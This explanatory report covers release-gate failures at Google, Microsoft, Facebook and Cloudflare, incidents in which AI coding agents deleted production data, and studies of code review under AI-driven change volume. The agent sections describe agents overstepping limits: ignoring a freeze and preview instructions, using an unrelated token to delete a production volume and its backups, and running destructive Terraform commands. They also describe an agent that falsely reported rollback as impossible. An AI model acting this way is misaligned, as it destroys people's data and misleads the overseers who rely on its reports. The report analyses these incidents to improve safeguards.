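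Microsoft plans both kinds of protection. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) lists smaller failure zones, separate gateway capacity and a change to how Teams traffic moves after a failure, and concludes that similar outages should not happen again if Microsoft completes the work. That is optimistic, because most of these measures limit how far a fault spreads but don't make the next latent defect easier to find. Some of the work will continue into 2027 and some has no date yet, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

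## Faults in the release machinery itself

Staged rollouts, canary checks and automated rollback all run on software, which has bugs too. At Google in 2016, Microsoft in 2020 and Facebook in 2021, such bugs let harmful changes through gates that should have stopped them.

### Google Compute Engine, April 2016: a failed canary that stopped nothing

Google Compute Engine rents virtual servers to customers. Google announces blocks of internet addresses to other networks so that traffic can reach those servers. It announces each block from several sites, and if one site stops announcing it, traffic goes to the next nearest. This account comes from Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine Incident #16007* (2016), and the times are Pacific.

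1. At 14:50 on 11 April, engineers removed a block of addresses that nobody was using. They had made changes like this before without trouble.
2. The removal had reached one configuration file but not a second, and the software that manages the network's configuration detected the mismatch. It should then have kept the old configuration. Because of a bug, it produced a new one with none of Compute Engine's addresses in it.
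3. The software tried the new configuration at one site, and the canary check correctly found it unsafe.
4. A second bug kept this result from the software that pushes configurations out, which treated the configuration as valid and began a staged rollout.
5. Site after site stopped announcing the addresses. Traffic moved to the remaining sites, so connections became slower but still worked.
6. At 18:14, a service that gives customers private connections failed in one Asian region, because fewer sites announced its addresses. Engineers began investigating what looked like a local fault.
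7. At 19:07, the last site received the configuration. By 19:09, more than 95% of incoming traffic was lost.

The engineers then reversed the most recent network changes without waiting to find the cause, and service returned at 19:27.

The staged rollout gave Google 53 minutes between the first alert and the faulty configuration reaching the last site, but the network routed around the failures, which hid how serious the problem was. Suppose 20 sites announce an address block and any one of them could carry all the traffic. When 19 have the faulty configuration, the error rate may still be close to zero, even though the next step will cut everyone off. A canary analysis that measured only errors would have approved nearly every stage.

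Google planned to monitor directly for lost capacity or redundancy, even while the service still worked. It also planned to compare the announced addresses before and after each change, to confirm that they were identical in size and coverage. As described, that comparison would also flag the removal of an unused block, so an engineer would have to confirm each intended difference. That is little extra work for a check that doesn't rely on the canary.

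### Azure Active Directory, September 2020: a test release that went to everyone

Azure Active Directory (Azure AD) checks people's identities when they sign in to Microsoft's services and to many other companies' applications. Microsoft normally releases changes to it over several days through five groups of machines, called rings. The first ring holds no customer data, and the second serves only Microsoft's own users.

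On 28 September 2020 Microsoft released an update, meant for the first ring, that made servers crash as they started. A test ring exists to catch this kind of fault. But according to Microsoft's root cause analysis (*RCA*, 2020), a latent defect stopped the release system from correctly reading the metadata specifying where the update should go, and the system sent it to all five rings at once.

The outage began at 21:25 UTC, and Microsoft's monitoring detected it within five minutes. At 22:02 engineers identified the cause and started an automated rollback, which failed because the same defect had corrupted the metadata. At 22:47 they began changing the servers' configuration by hand, without using the release system, and finished at 23:59. Most customers could sign in normally by 00:23, almost three hours after the outage began.

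Microsoft says in its summary that it turned to automated rollback "within minutes", but its timeline shows a gap of 37 minutes. A working rollback would therefore not have spared customers the first half hour or so, though it might have spared them much of the next two hours and twenty minutes.

During most of the outage, 17% of sign-in requests succeeded in the Americas, compared with 81% in Europe. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft posts root cause analysis for this week's big Microsoft 365 login* (2020) reports the first figure as 17% of users in the United States, which is a different measure. People who had already signed in were less likely to notice the outage.

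Six years earlier, after an Azure outage in November 2014, Microsoft concluded that its rules for testing and staging changes had relied on "human decisions and protocol", and it built them into the release tools. Azure AD's release system was a different tool. The reform was sensible, but a defect in a release tool can affect any release that goes through it, whereas an engineer who forgets a rule usually spoils only one.

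After the 2020 outage, Microsoft fixed the defect, changed the rollback system so it could restore the last good metadata, and started adding further protections in phases. Azure AD failed again in March 2021, before that work was finished. Microsoft's *Notification* puts both outages in the same class of risk. The first phase protected the addition of a new key, but protection for removing one was not due until mid-2021.

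### Facebook, October 2021: engineers locked out

Facebook's data centres are connected by a private network called the backbone. On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the backbone's spare capacity disconnected the whole backbone. Facebook had a tool that audits such commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one, as Facebook (2021) reported the next day.

A second automatic system made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites run the DNS servers that the rest of the internet uses to find Facebook. If a site can't reach the data centres, it stops announcing its DNS servers to other networks, since this usually means its own connection is bad. The rule works well when one site has a problem, but with the backbone gone, every site applied it, and the DNS servers became unreachable while still running. After its October 2025 outage, AWS decided to limit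 how much capacity can be removed because of failed health checks, which addresses a similar weakness.

Facebook's engineers couldn't reach the data centres over the normal network. Their out-of-band access, a separate route meant for emergencies, was also down, and many of the internal tools for investigating the problem needed DNS. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where strict security slowed both getting in and altering the equipment. They brought services back gradually, because individual data centres were using tens of megawatts less power than usual and suddenly restoring that load could have caused new failures. Facebook had practised restarting whole regions in drills it calls "storms", which helped, but it had never simulated losing the backbone.

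Facebook considers slower recovery an acceptable tradeoff for better day-to-day security. That tradeoff justifies the locked doors, but Facebook's report doesn't explain why the emergency network failed at the same time as the main one.

The report also leaves out how the audit tool failed. *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the company declined to give more details. The tool may have passed the command as safe, crashed before finishing its check, or flagged the command as unsafe without blocking it. Fred Cohen, a security consultant quoted in the article, argues that no single act should have such consequences, since all tools have bugs. A separate limit on how many connections one command can close would have worked however the audit tool failed.

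### Gates that proceed by default

Google's push software evidently needed no approval from the canary before it continued. The difference between two ways of writing such a rule is small:

```
Proceeds by default:  if the result is "fail", stop; otherwise continue
Stops by default:     if the result is "pass", continue; otherwise stop
```

The two rules behave differently only when the result is missing or unreadable, so a team can't tell from ordinary use which one it has.

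Missing results matter because harmful changes are more likely to produce them. A crashed server, for example, may send no error reports. Suppose an operator makes 10,000 changes, of which 200 are harmful, and results go missing for 10% of the harmful changes and 0.1% of the harmless ones. That leaves 20 harmful changes and about 10 harmless ones without a result. The first rule would let all of these through, and about two thirds of them would be harmful, compared with 2% of all changes. The second rule would delay about 10 harmless changes while an engineer looked into them.

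Azure AD's release system had a related problem. It had a destination for the update but couldn't read it, and sent the update to every ring. A safer system would refuse to release any update whose destination it can't read. The Facebook case may not belong here, since nobody outside the company knows what the audit tool did.

In February 2026, Cloudflare had an outage of the same type as Azure AD's. Some Cloudflare customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, and Cloudflare had been removing these by hand when customers asked. As part of "Code Orange", it wrote a task to automate this. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the task was supposed to fetch only the blocks awaiting deletion from the database, but it left the filter's value blank. The database software ignored the blank filter and returned every block, and the task started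 deleting them all.

An engineer stopped the task after 50 minutes, when it had removed about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total. At that pace it would have removed the rest in less than two and a half hours. Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would follow but not the task running by itself, and its test data was not realistic enough to show the error. It now plans to add a circuit breaker to stop changes that remove too much too quickly.

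The AI agent at the web shop could make this mistake when it deletes storage volumes. Its script is meant to request a list of volumes labeled "unused" from the hosting company. If it sends a blank label instead, the reply may list every volume the shop has. The script should reject a blank label and stop if the list is longer than the one the owner approved.

### Waiting for an explicit pass

Microsoft has described the most detailed version of the second rule, for Azure Front Door. Each server runs an extra process called Food Taster, which handles no customer traffic and loads each new configuration first (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025, *Azure Front Door*). The server's main process loads the same file and passes it on to the processes that serve customers only if Food Taster returns "Config OK". If the file crashes Food Taster, the rest of the server keeps running with the old configuration.

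An explicit pass is useful only if the check has finished. In the October 2025 outage, servers reported success and then crashed during a later clean-up step. Microsoft first blamed a software defect that let the change bypass its safety checks, according to a statement quoted by The Stack, but in December it said the checks had run and the change had passed them. To improve the checks, Microsoft made the processing synchronous, so a server now finishes all of it before reporting. Microsoft says each stage can now detect an incompatible configuration within ten seconds.

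This caution slows releases. Customers' settings used to reach the whole network in five to ten minutes, but took about 45 minutes after the outage. Microsoft expected to return to nearly the old speed once Food Taster was running everywhere.

A release gate should fail closed, meaning that it blocks changes when it breaks, because the working version normally stays in place. The main exception is an urgent fix, for which the operator needs some way around the broken gate. Cloudflare's traffic software, by contrast, usually fails open, carrying on without any feature whose configuration it can't use, because blocking all visitors would itself be an outage.

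### Recovery tools that fail with the system

Being able to bypass a release gate is both dangerous and necessary. On 7 October 2025, a defect in Azure Front Door produced faulty data, which the protection system blocked. Two days later, engineers cleaning up the stuck data by hand bypassed that system, and the data spread. This disrupted service for about 6% of customers or traffic in Europe and 16% in Africa (Microsoft doesn't specify whether it measured customers or traffic). Tiwari and colleagues say that Microsoft has since made the protection impossible to bypass, even for maintenance. Yet in 2020, Azure AD recovered only because engineers could work around a broken release system.

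One compromise is an emergency route that can only restore a version that has already run successfully. Azure AD's engineers could have used one in 2020 because they only needed to undo an update. It would not have helped push stuck data past a gate.

The emergency route also has to keep working when the normal one doesn't. Azure AD's rollback relied on metadata that the release system had damaged, and AWS's DNS automation in October 2025 could not repair the state it had created. Before Cloudflare created its backup logins, only a handful of people had emergency access, and only to a limited set of tools.

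On each Azure Front Door server, a master process accepted new configurations and also managed the processes that served customers, so a bad configuration that crashed the master took down the whole server. Restarting meant reloading hundreds of thousands of configurations, which took about 4.5 hours. Microsoft has changed the design so that the other processes keep serving customers without the master. By December 2025 it had cut the restart to about an hour, and it aimed for less than ten minutes by March 2026.

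The web shop's owner can check the recovery route by listing what it depends on. If the rollback script runs on one of the ten servers that the agent is replacing, or reads its password from the shop's database, it may fail when the owner needs it. The owner should keep the script and the password somewhere the agent's plan can't affect.

### Testing a gate with known-bad changes

A gate that approves everything looks the same as a working gate until a bad change arrives. Operators can find out sooner by submitting changes they know to be bad and checking that the rollout stops. The test has to cover the whole chain. Google's canary check would have passed if tested alone, because it returned the right result and the fault was in a later step.

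| Deliberate fault | Correct result | Outage it resembles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A configuration with missing addresses, sent to an isolated site | The canary fails and the push stops | Google, 2016 |
| A harmless update with damaged metadata | The release system sends it nowhere | Azure AD, 2020 |
| A command to disconnect the backbone, with the final step disabled | The audit tool blocks it | Facebook, 2021 |
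| A deletion request with a blank filter, on a copy of the database | The database software returns an error | Cloudflare, February 2026 |

These tests might not have prevented the outages. Google doesn't say whether its second bug lost all failed canary results or only some, and a test would have reliably caught the bug only if it lost all of them. Facebook would have had to think of testing a command that was supposed to be harmless.

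Passing a few tests is also weak evidence that a gate works. If a gate misses a share *m* of the bad changes of some kind, the chance that it stops *n* of them in a row is (1 − *m*)^*n*. A gate that misses 5% of them has a 21% chance of stopping 30 in a row. To rule out a miss rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the operator needs about 300 tests without a single miss. Automation makes that many tests practical, but only for the kinds of fault the engineers thought to include.

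None of these operators' reports gives such a result. Microsoft says it runs more rollback drills for Azure AD but doesn't say how many succeeded. Cloudflare doesn't say how long its staff took to regain access in its April drill. The ten seconds and 45 minutes at Azure Front Door measure how fast the system works, not how many bad configurations it would miss.

Qiu and colleagues gave Terraform's "validate" command deliberately faulty configurations, and it missed most of them. This is the closest thing to a published measurement of how often release checks miss faults. The command was never meant to catch everything, so the result is weak evidence about canaries or audit tools. But the method needs only a set of known faults and a count of how many the check catches, so operators could test their own gates the same way.

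## Production incidents involving AI agents

People or ordinary programs made the changes behind all the outages described so far. Since mid-2025, several published cases have involved an AI agent that changed or deleted a live system. The evidence for these cases is weaker than for the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages, because few have a proper post-mortem. Most accounts come from the customer who lost the data, from anonymous employees, or from a company defending its product.

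### Replit, July 2025: a freeze that nothing enforced

On Replit's platform, users describe a program in ordinary language and an AI agent writes and runs it. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, tried it in July 2025 and posted about it as he went. During a freeze, when nobody may change the live system, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

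The agent ran its commands without proposing them first, although SFist (2025) reports that Lemkin had told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", in effect asking for a preview and an approval step. But these instructions, like the freeze, were apparently only text for the model to follow, and the agent could write to the live database throughout. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the platform would automatically separate development databases from production ones. This separation would have protected Lemkin's data even if the model had followed none of his instructions. Masad also promised better rollback and a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

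The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, says that rollbacks reverse database changes, and Lemkin recovered the data by hand. However, OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI incident monitor entry with an AI-written summary, describes the loss as permanent.

Many reports also repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". A log of its commands would be better evidence, because a model writes such an explanation after the event and this agent had already been wrong about the rollback.

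### Kiro, December 2025: Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about the cause

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025. In mid-December, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, went down for 13 hours in one of AWS's two Regions in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

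By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, and AWS normally requires a second person to approve a change like this. Employees told the newspaper that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that no second person had to approve this change.

Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and says the same problem could have happened with any tool or by hand. It says the event affected one service in one of its 39 Regions and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

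The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence but did not deny that Kiro made the change. If the newspaper is right, the deletion was the trigger and the role was the root cause, so both accounts could be correct. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but most engineers would probably treat deleting a live environment as a last resort.

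LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) identifies permissions as the main problem. It quotes Kashif Nazir, a technical architect at Cloudhouse, who worries that companies give agents permissions nobody has properly thought through. Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for production access, which also suggests that permissions were the main problem. AWS's usual release pipeline already blocks unreviewed changes, so Kiro's change presumably bypassed it, including the one-box stage and the waves.

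The Financial Times also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon told the newspaper that this outage had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the affected system was internal, but neither Amazon nor the newspaper has published enough detail to check. Public catalogues add little independent evidence. The five reports listed under AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) include Amazon's rebuttal and several articles that repeat the newspaper's account.

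### Amazon's online shop, March 2026: a disputed approval rule

In early March 2026, Amazon's website and shopping app failed for nearly six hours, and the company attributed the failure to an erroneous software deployment. The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* then quoted a briefing note for a meeting of Amazon's retail engineers. The note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics. According to the newspaper, the note also required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change.

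Amazon disputes most of this. It says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon says its systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. The company also says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI are false, and it told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon adds that the Financial Times has corrected some of its original claims.

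*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), also in Fortune, cites a Financial Times report that someone had removed the reference to AI-assisted changes from the document before the meeting. The newspaper had seen both versions. The article also cites a CNBC report that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who wrote to staff about the outages, planned "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the shop.

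These accounts might be compatible, since the briefing note could describe a rule that Amazon never adopted, and the extra checks on critical deployments could apply to every change, whoever wrote it. But no public document shows whether the approval rule ever took effect, so The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* goes too far in reporting it as settled.

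Amazon's phrase "AI-written code" is also narrower than it seems, because it excludes outages that an engineer may cause by changing a setting on an AI tool's advice. Someone reading the old wiki page directly might have noticed its date. But no agent made a change in this incident, so it provides little evidence about agents that carry out their own plans.

### A teaching site, February 2026: the old state file came back

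In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes losing the course platform of DataTalks.Club, a site he runs that offers free data courses. He was moving a different website to AWS and using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run Terraform.

1. Grigorev added the new website to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep the two separate.
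2. On 26 February he ran Terraform from a new laptop, but the state file, Terraform's record of what exists, was still on his old one. Terraform therefore treated everything as missing and began creating a second copy. He noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled.
3. He told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those.
4. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
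5. The agent wrote that it would switch to the "terraform destroy" command because this would be cleaner, and he let it continue. The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backups.

Grigorev let the command run because he thought it would remove only the duplicates, which was sensible, but the command used the wrong state file. The preview would probably have exposed the mistake, since it would have listed the course database among the things to destroy. But he had stopped reading the plans himself, and the command ran with automatic approval, without waiting for confirmation. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the agent could destroy the live platform only after the old state file was restored.

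AWS support found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) still describes the data as lost.

Grigorev blames himself for the incident. His agent can no longer run commands or write files, so he reads every plan and carries it out himself. He also turned on deletion protection and set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night a job builds a new database from the latest backup and checks that it can read the data. That test is probably his most useful change, because he had never fully tested whether he could restore the platform before the incident.

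### PocketOS, April 2026: nine seconds and one request

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Crane, has published the fullest account of the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He wrote it while angry and after contacting lawyers, so his judgements about his suppliers should be read with some caution.

On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment. When it found mismatched credentials, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It used a token (a password for programs) that it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage domain names, but Railway did not limit what its tokens could do. The request took nine seconds and deleted the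 production database along with its backups, which were on the same volume. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old.

On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Here too, the prompt included an instruction from Cursor's rules not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Railway had a gate that could have worked, a 48-hour delay before a deletion took effect, but it covered only deletions that people made through the website. Deletions requested by programs took effect at once, according to Tom's Hardware. The delay now covers both routes. Railway had also recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full.

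Crane blamed the systems around the model more than the model itself, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. In Railway's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab points out that the request was authenticated. Authentication shows that the request came with a valid token, but not that the token's owner wanted the deletion.

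This was much like the last step of the web shop agent's plan, which was to delete storage volumes. The shop's owner would at least see that step before it ran. But if the agent could find a token as powerful as Crane's, it could delete a volume without putting the deletion in a plan.

### Later cases with thinner evidence

In September 2026 a software developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* explains that he had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the agent's eleven repair jobs went well. In the last one it had to clear a test folder containing 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to files stored elsewhere.

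An AI agent deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds while cleaning up a test copy of a project that contained only 7,332, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The agent had written its own clean-up script, which protected only the top level of links and followed deeper ones into the live files. The script also destroyed the project's stored history, and the developer had no copy elsewhere. He has since deleted his post about the incident, and nobody seems to have verified it independently. If his account is accurate, the loss would have been prevented by a check that stopped the script when it found far more than the expected 7,000 or so files.

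Agents have also reportedly deleted work outside software companies. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes how an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season in October. In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to correct page numbers and lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

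### The cases against the four gates

In this table, "absent" means there was no such gate, and "effective" means the gate stopped or repaired the harm. An instruction in a prompt counts as a gate, even though nothing enforced it.

| Case | Human approval | Preview | Staged exposure | Reversal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit, July 2025 | Bypassed | Bypassed | Absent | Effective |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Bypassed, according to the Financial Times | Unknown | Probably bypassed | Unknown; 13-hour interruption |
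| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Passed | Bypassed | Absent | Effective after 24 hours, from a backup AWS found |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Bypassed | Absent | Absent | Delay bypassed; effective within about three days, through Railway |
| Developer's files, September 2026 | Unknown | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Approval failed for different reasons. Grigorev saw what the agent was about to do and misjudged it, so better information might have helped him. At Replit and PocketOS, nobody saw the deletion beforehand, so a more careful reviewer would have made no difference.

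Reversal is the only gate that the table marks as effective, partly because of what gets published. If an approval or a preview stops an agent from deleting a database, there is no incident to write about. A rollback repairs harm that people have already noticed, so its successes appear in the news alongside its failures. The recoveries at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS also depended on copies that the owners didn't know existed, so they are weak evidence that either owner had a working rollback.

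All five cases are deletions, whereas most of the outages in earlier sections came from faulty code or configuration. Agents may be unusually prone to deleting things, but deletions also attract more press coverage. If an agent writes a slightly wrong setting that slows a service for an hour, the operator will probably record the incident as an ordinary bad change.

Three of the five cases come from individuals or small firms, which often had nobody else to approve a change, and the September developer was apparently working alone too. These cases therefore show little about how an agent would behave in a release process like AWS's. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane also chose to publicise their losses, which large companies rarely do.

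People can also be too quick to blame AI. After the outages of November 2026, Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with its failure, and the head of the FAA said there was no evidence of an AI-related cause for the air traffic disruption, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?*.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a report by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells protection against such damage, and a failure rate can't be calculated from these cases without a count of all the changes that agents made. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools than without them. It probably has the records to compare the two rates, but it hasn't published them.

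## Reviewing changes when AI multiplies their number

Most AI-written changes reach a live service the same way other changes do. A developer or an agent submits a pull request, which is a proposed change that someone reviews before it joins the main code. AI tools produce pull requests faster than people can read them, so reviewers can end up reading less and less of what they approve, even if the team still requires approval.

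The most detailed record of this is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes.

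The researchers compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. They attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to AI, but the size is uncertain because developers chose when to start. The firm also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so most companies should expect a smaller rise.

### Seven minutes a change

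Suppose a team reviews 100 changes a day at 15 minutes each, which takes 25 hours. If the number rises to 209 and the hours stay the same, each change gets about 7 minutes. The changes at this company also got longer, from a median of 35 lines to 61. At those lengths, review time would fall from about 26 seconds a line to about 7.

The company's reviewers skipped some changes and skimmed others. Pull requests rose 3.1 times but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share approved without comment stayed at about half. Over the same period, the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

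Quality seemed to hold up. Developers merged 85% of pull requests at the end, against 91% at the start, and the share of changes that were reverts (changes undoing an earlier one) fell slightly. As He and colleagues conclude, this is evidence against a sudden collapse, but it doesn't show much more. The merge rate depends on the judgment of the same hurried reviewers. Reverts per developer still rose 1.4-fold, and users are affected by the number of bad changes, whatever their share. Bug-fixing pull requests rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes. The researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or new, and they had no figures for outages.

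Public projects show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Reviewers also seem to choose what to skip. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), projects that sometimes merge without review skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their refactors (rewrites meant to leave behaviour unchanged) and 25% of their bug fixes.

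### More code, fewer extra releases

If people are the bottleneck, a large increase in code should produce a much smaller increase in finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tested this on more than 100,000 GitHub developers by matching those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. With the newest tools, agents that work on their own, developers saved 180% more edits to their code. Releases rose only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the paper. App marketplaces gained a moderate number of new apps, but total usage didn't rise.

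Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. The standard formula shows how strict this limit is:

```
output = (½ × AI effort^(−3) + ½ × human effort^(−3))^(−1/3)
```

The exponent −3 comes from the 0.25 (1 − 1/0.25 = −3), and the equal weights are an assumption made here for illustration. If AI effort triples and human effort stays at 1, output rises by 24%, and the rise never exceeds 26% however much AI effort grows. The study doesn't show that review in particular is the bottleneck, since releases also need testing and decisions about what to build. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, and matching can't remove every difference between adopters and non-adopters.

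Surveys are less reassuring about stability. DORA surveyed software professionals in June and July 2025 for Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). DORA's earlier surveys had found no sign that outside approval reduced failures. In the 2025 survey, 95% of respondents relied on AI, and 30% had little or no trust in the code it produced. RedMonk (2025), an analyst firm, quotes the main result, that AI adoption is "currently associated with increasing instability" in software delivery. AI adoption was also associated with higher throughput, after being associated with lower throughput a year earlier.

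This doesn't necessarily conflict with the flat revert rate at the single company, because DORA surveyed people at many firms, most of which presumably had fewer resources for the transition. But DORA's data are self-reported, and the causation could run the other way, since a team already struggling with failures might turn to AI for help.

### Sending only the risky changes to people

Requiring a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted change, a rule that Amazon denies adopting, would make the review queue longer. Meta no longer sends some changes to human reviewers. In a year, the number of changes per developer at Meta rose 51% and the number of lines per change rose 105.9%, so each developer produced about 3.1 times as many lines.

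Meta's method relies on a risk score, a model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause a serious fault. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version on past changes. The riskiest 5% by score included 18.7% of the changes that had caused severe incidents, the riskiest 10% included 27.9%, and the riskiest half 84.6%.

The team with 209 changes a day could use a score like this to have people read only the riskier half. Each of those changes would get about 14 minutes of review, close to the original 15. If the score worked as well as Meta's, about 15% of the changes that cause severe incidents would be in the half nobody read. Reviewers may also approve dangerous changes that they do read.

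Meta now combines the score with other checks in a system called RADAR. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe how it handles a change written by an AI agent from a runbook, which is a stored prompt for one type of edit:

1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, and any runbook that has caused a production incident in the past 60 days or has too many reverts.
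2. The risk score must place the change among the safest 20% of all changes, or the safest 50% if Meta has put the runbook on an approved list.
3. An AI reviewer reads the code and must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that every part of it is of a safe type, such as removing unused code.
4. The change waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it.

A runbook resembles ITIL's standard change, because people approve a procedure once instead of each time it is used. RADAR is stricter because it also checks the agent's output each time. The 60-day record could mislead, as Rogers' five earlier successes did, but it is better evidence about the next run because it covers repeated runs of one type of edit, while Rogers' network changes all differed from one another.

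RADAR has reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 without waiting for a person. At Meta, the changes RADAR reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the production incident rate. Much of this difference must come from selection, because RADAR merges only changes that already look safe. Even before review, changes in the riskier half of the 2024 test were about 5.5 times as likely to cause a severe incident as those in the safer half (84.6 ÷ 15.4).

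A fairer test would send a random tenth of the qualifying changes to human reviewers and compare the results, but Meta doesn't report one. The nearest evidence is in a footnote. Experts examined the incidents by hand and judged that human reviewers had detected none of them, which probably means human review would not have prevented them. Adams and colleagues also say RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which can't be literally true. Their other figure, a 35% cut in the time changes spend in review, is more useful.

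### What AI reviewers catch

Other teams still review every change but have an AI model do the first reading, or all of it. Three recent tests measured how many faults such reviewers find. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI reviewer's first five comments named the bug in each of 1,000 past changes to open-source projects. People had later confirmed all of these bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) is a similar test with 584 known defects. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gave three Claude models 90 patches to review, all of which had passed a benchmark's tests. Stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 of them were wrong.

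| Test | Faults caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yang, He and colleagues | 71.9% by the best model, Claude Opus 5 | Not measured |
| *CR-Bench-v2* | About a third by the best systems; 8.1% by Gemini Code Assist | Measured as the share of comments that are useful |
| Shen and colleagues | 22% to 55%, depending on the model and how hard it worked | 27 in 315 reviews of correct patches, or 8.6% |

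The experiments aren't directly comparable, because they used different models and different faults. Shen and colleagues chose wrong patches that had already passed one set of tests, so their reviewers faced harder cases. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked, so the true catch rate could be higher. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses this kind of review gate.

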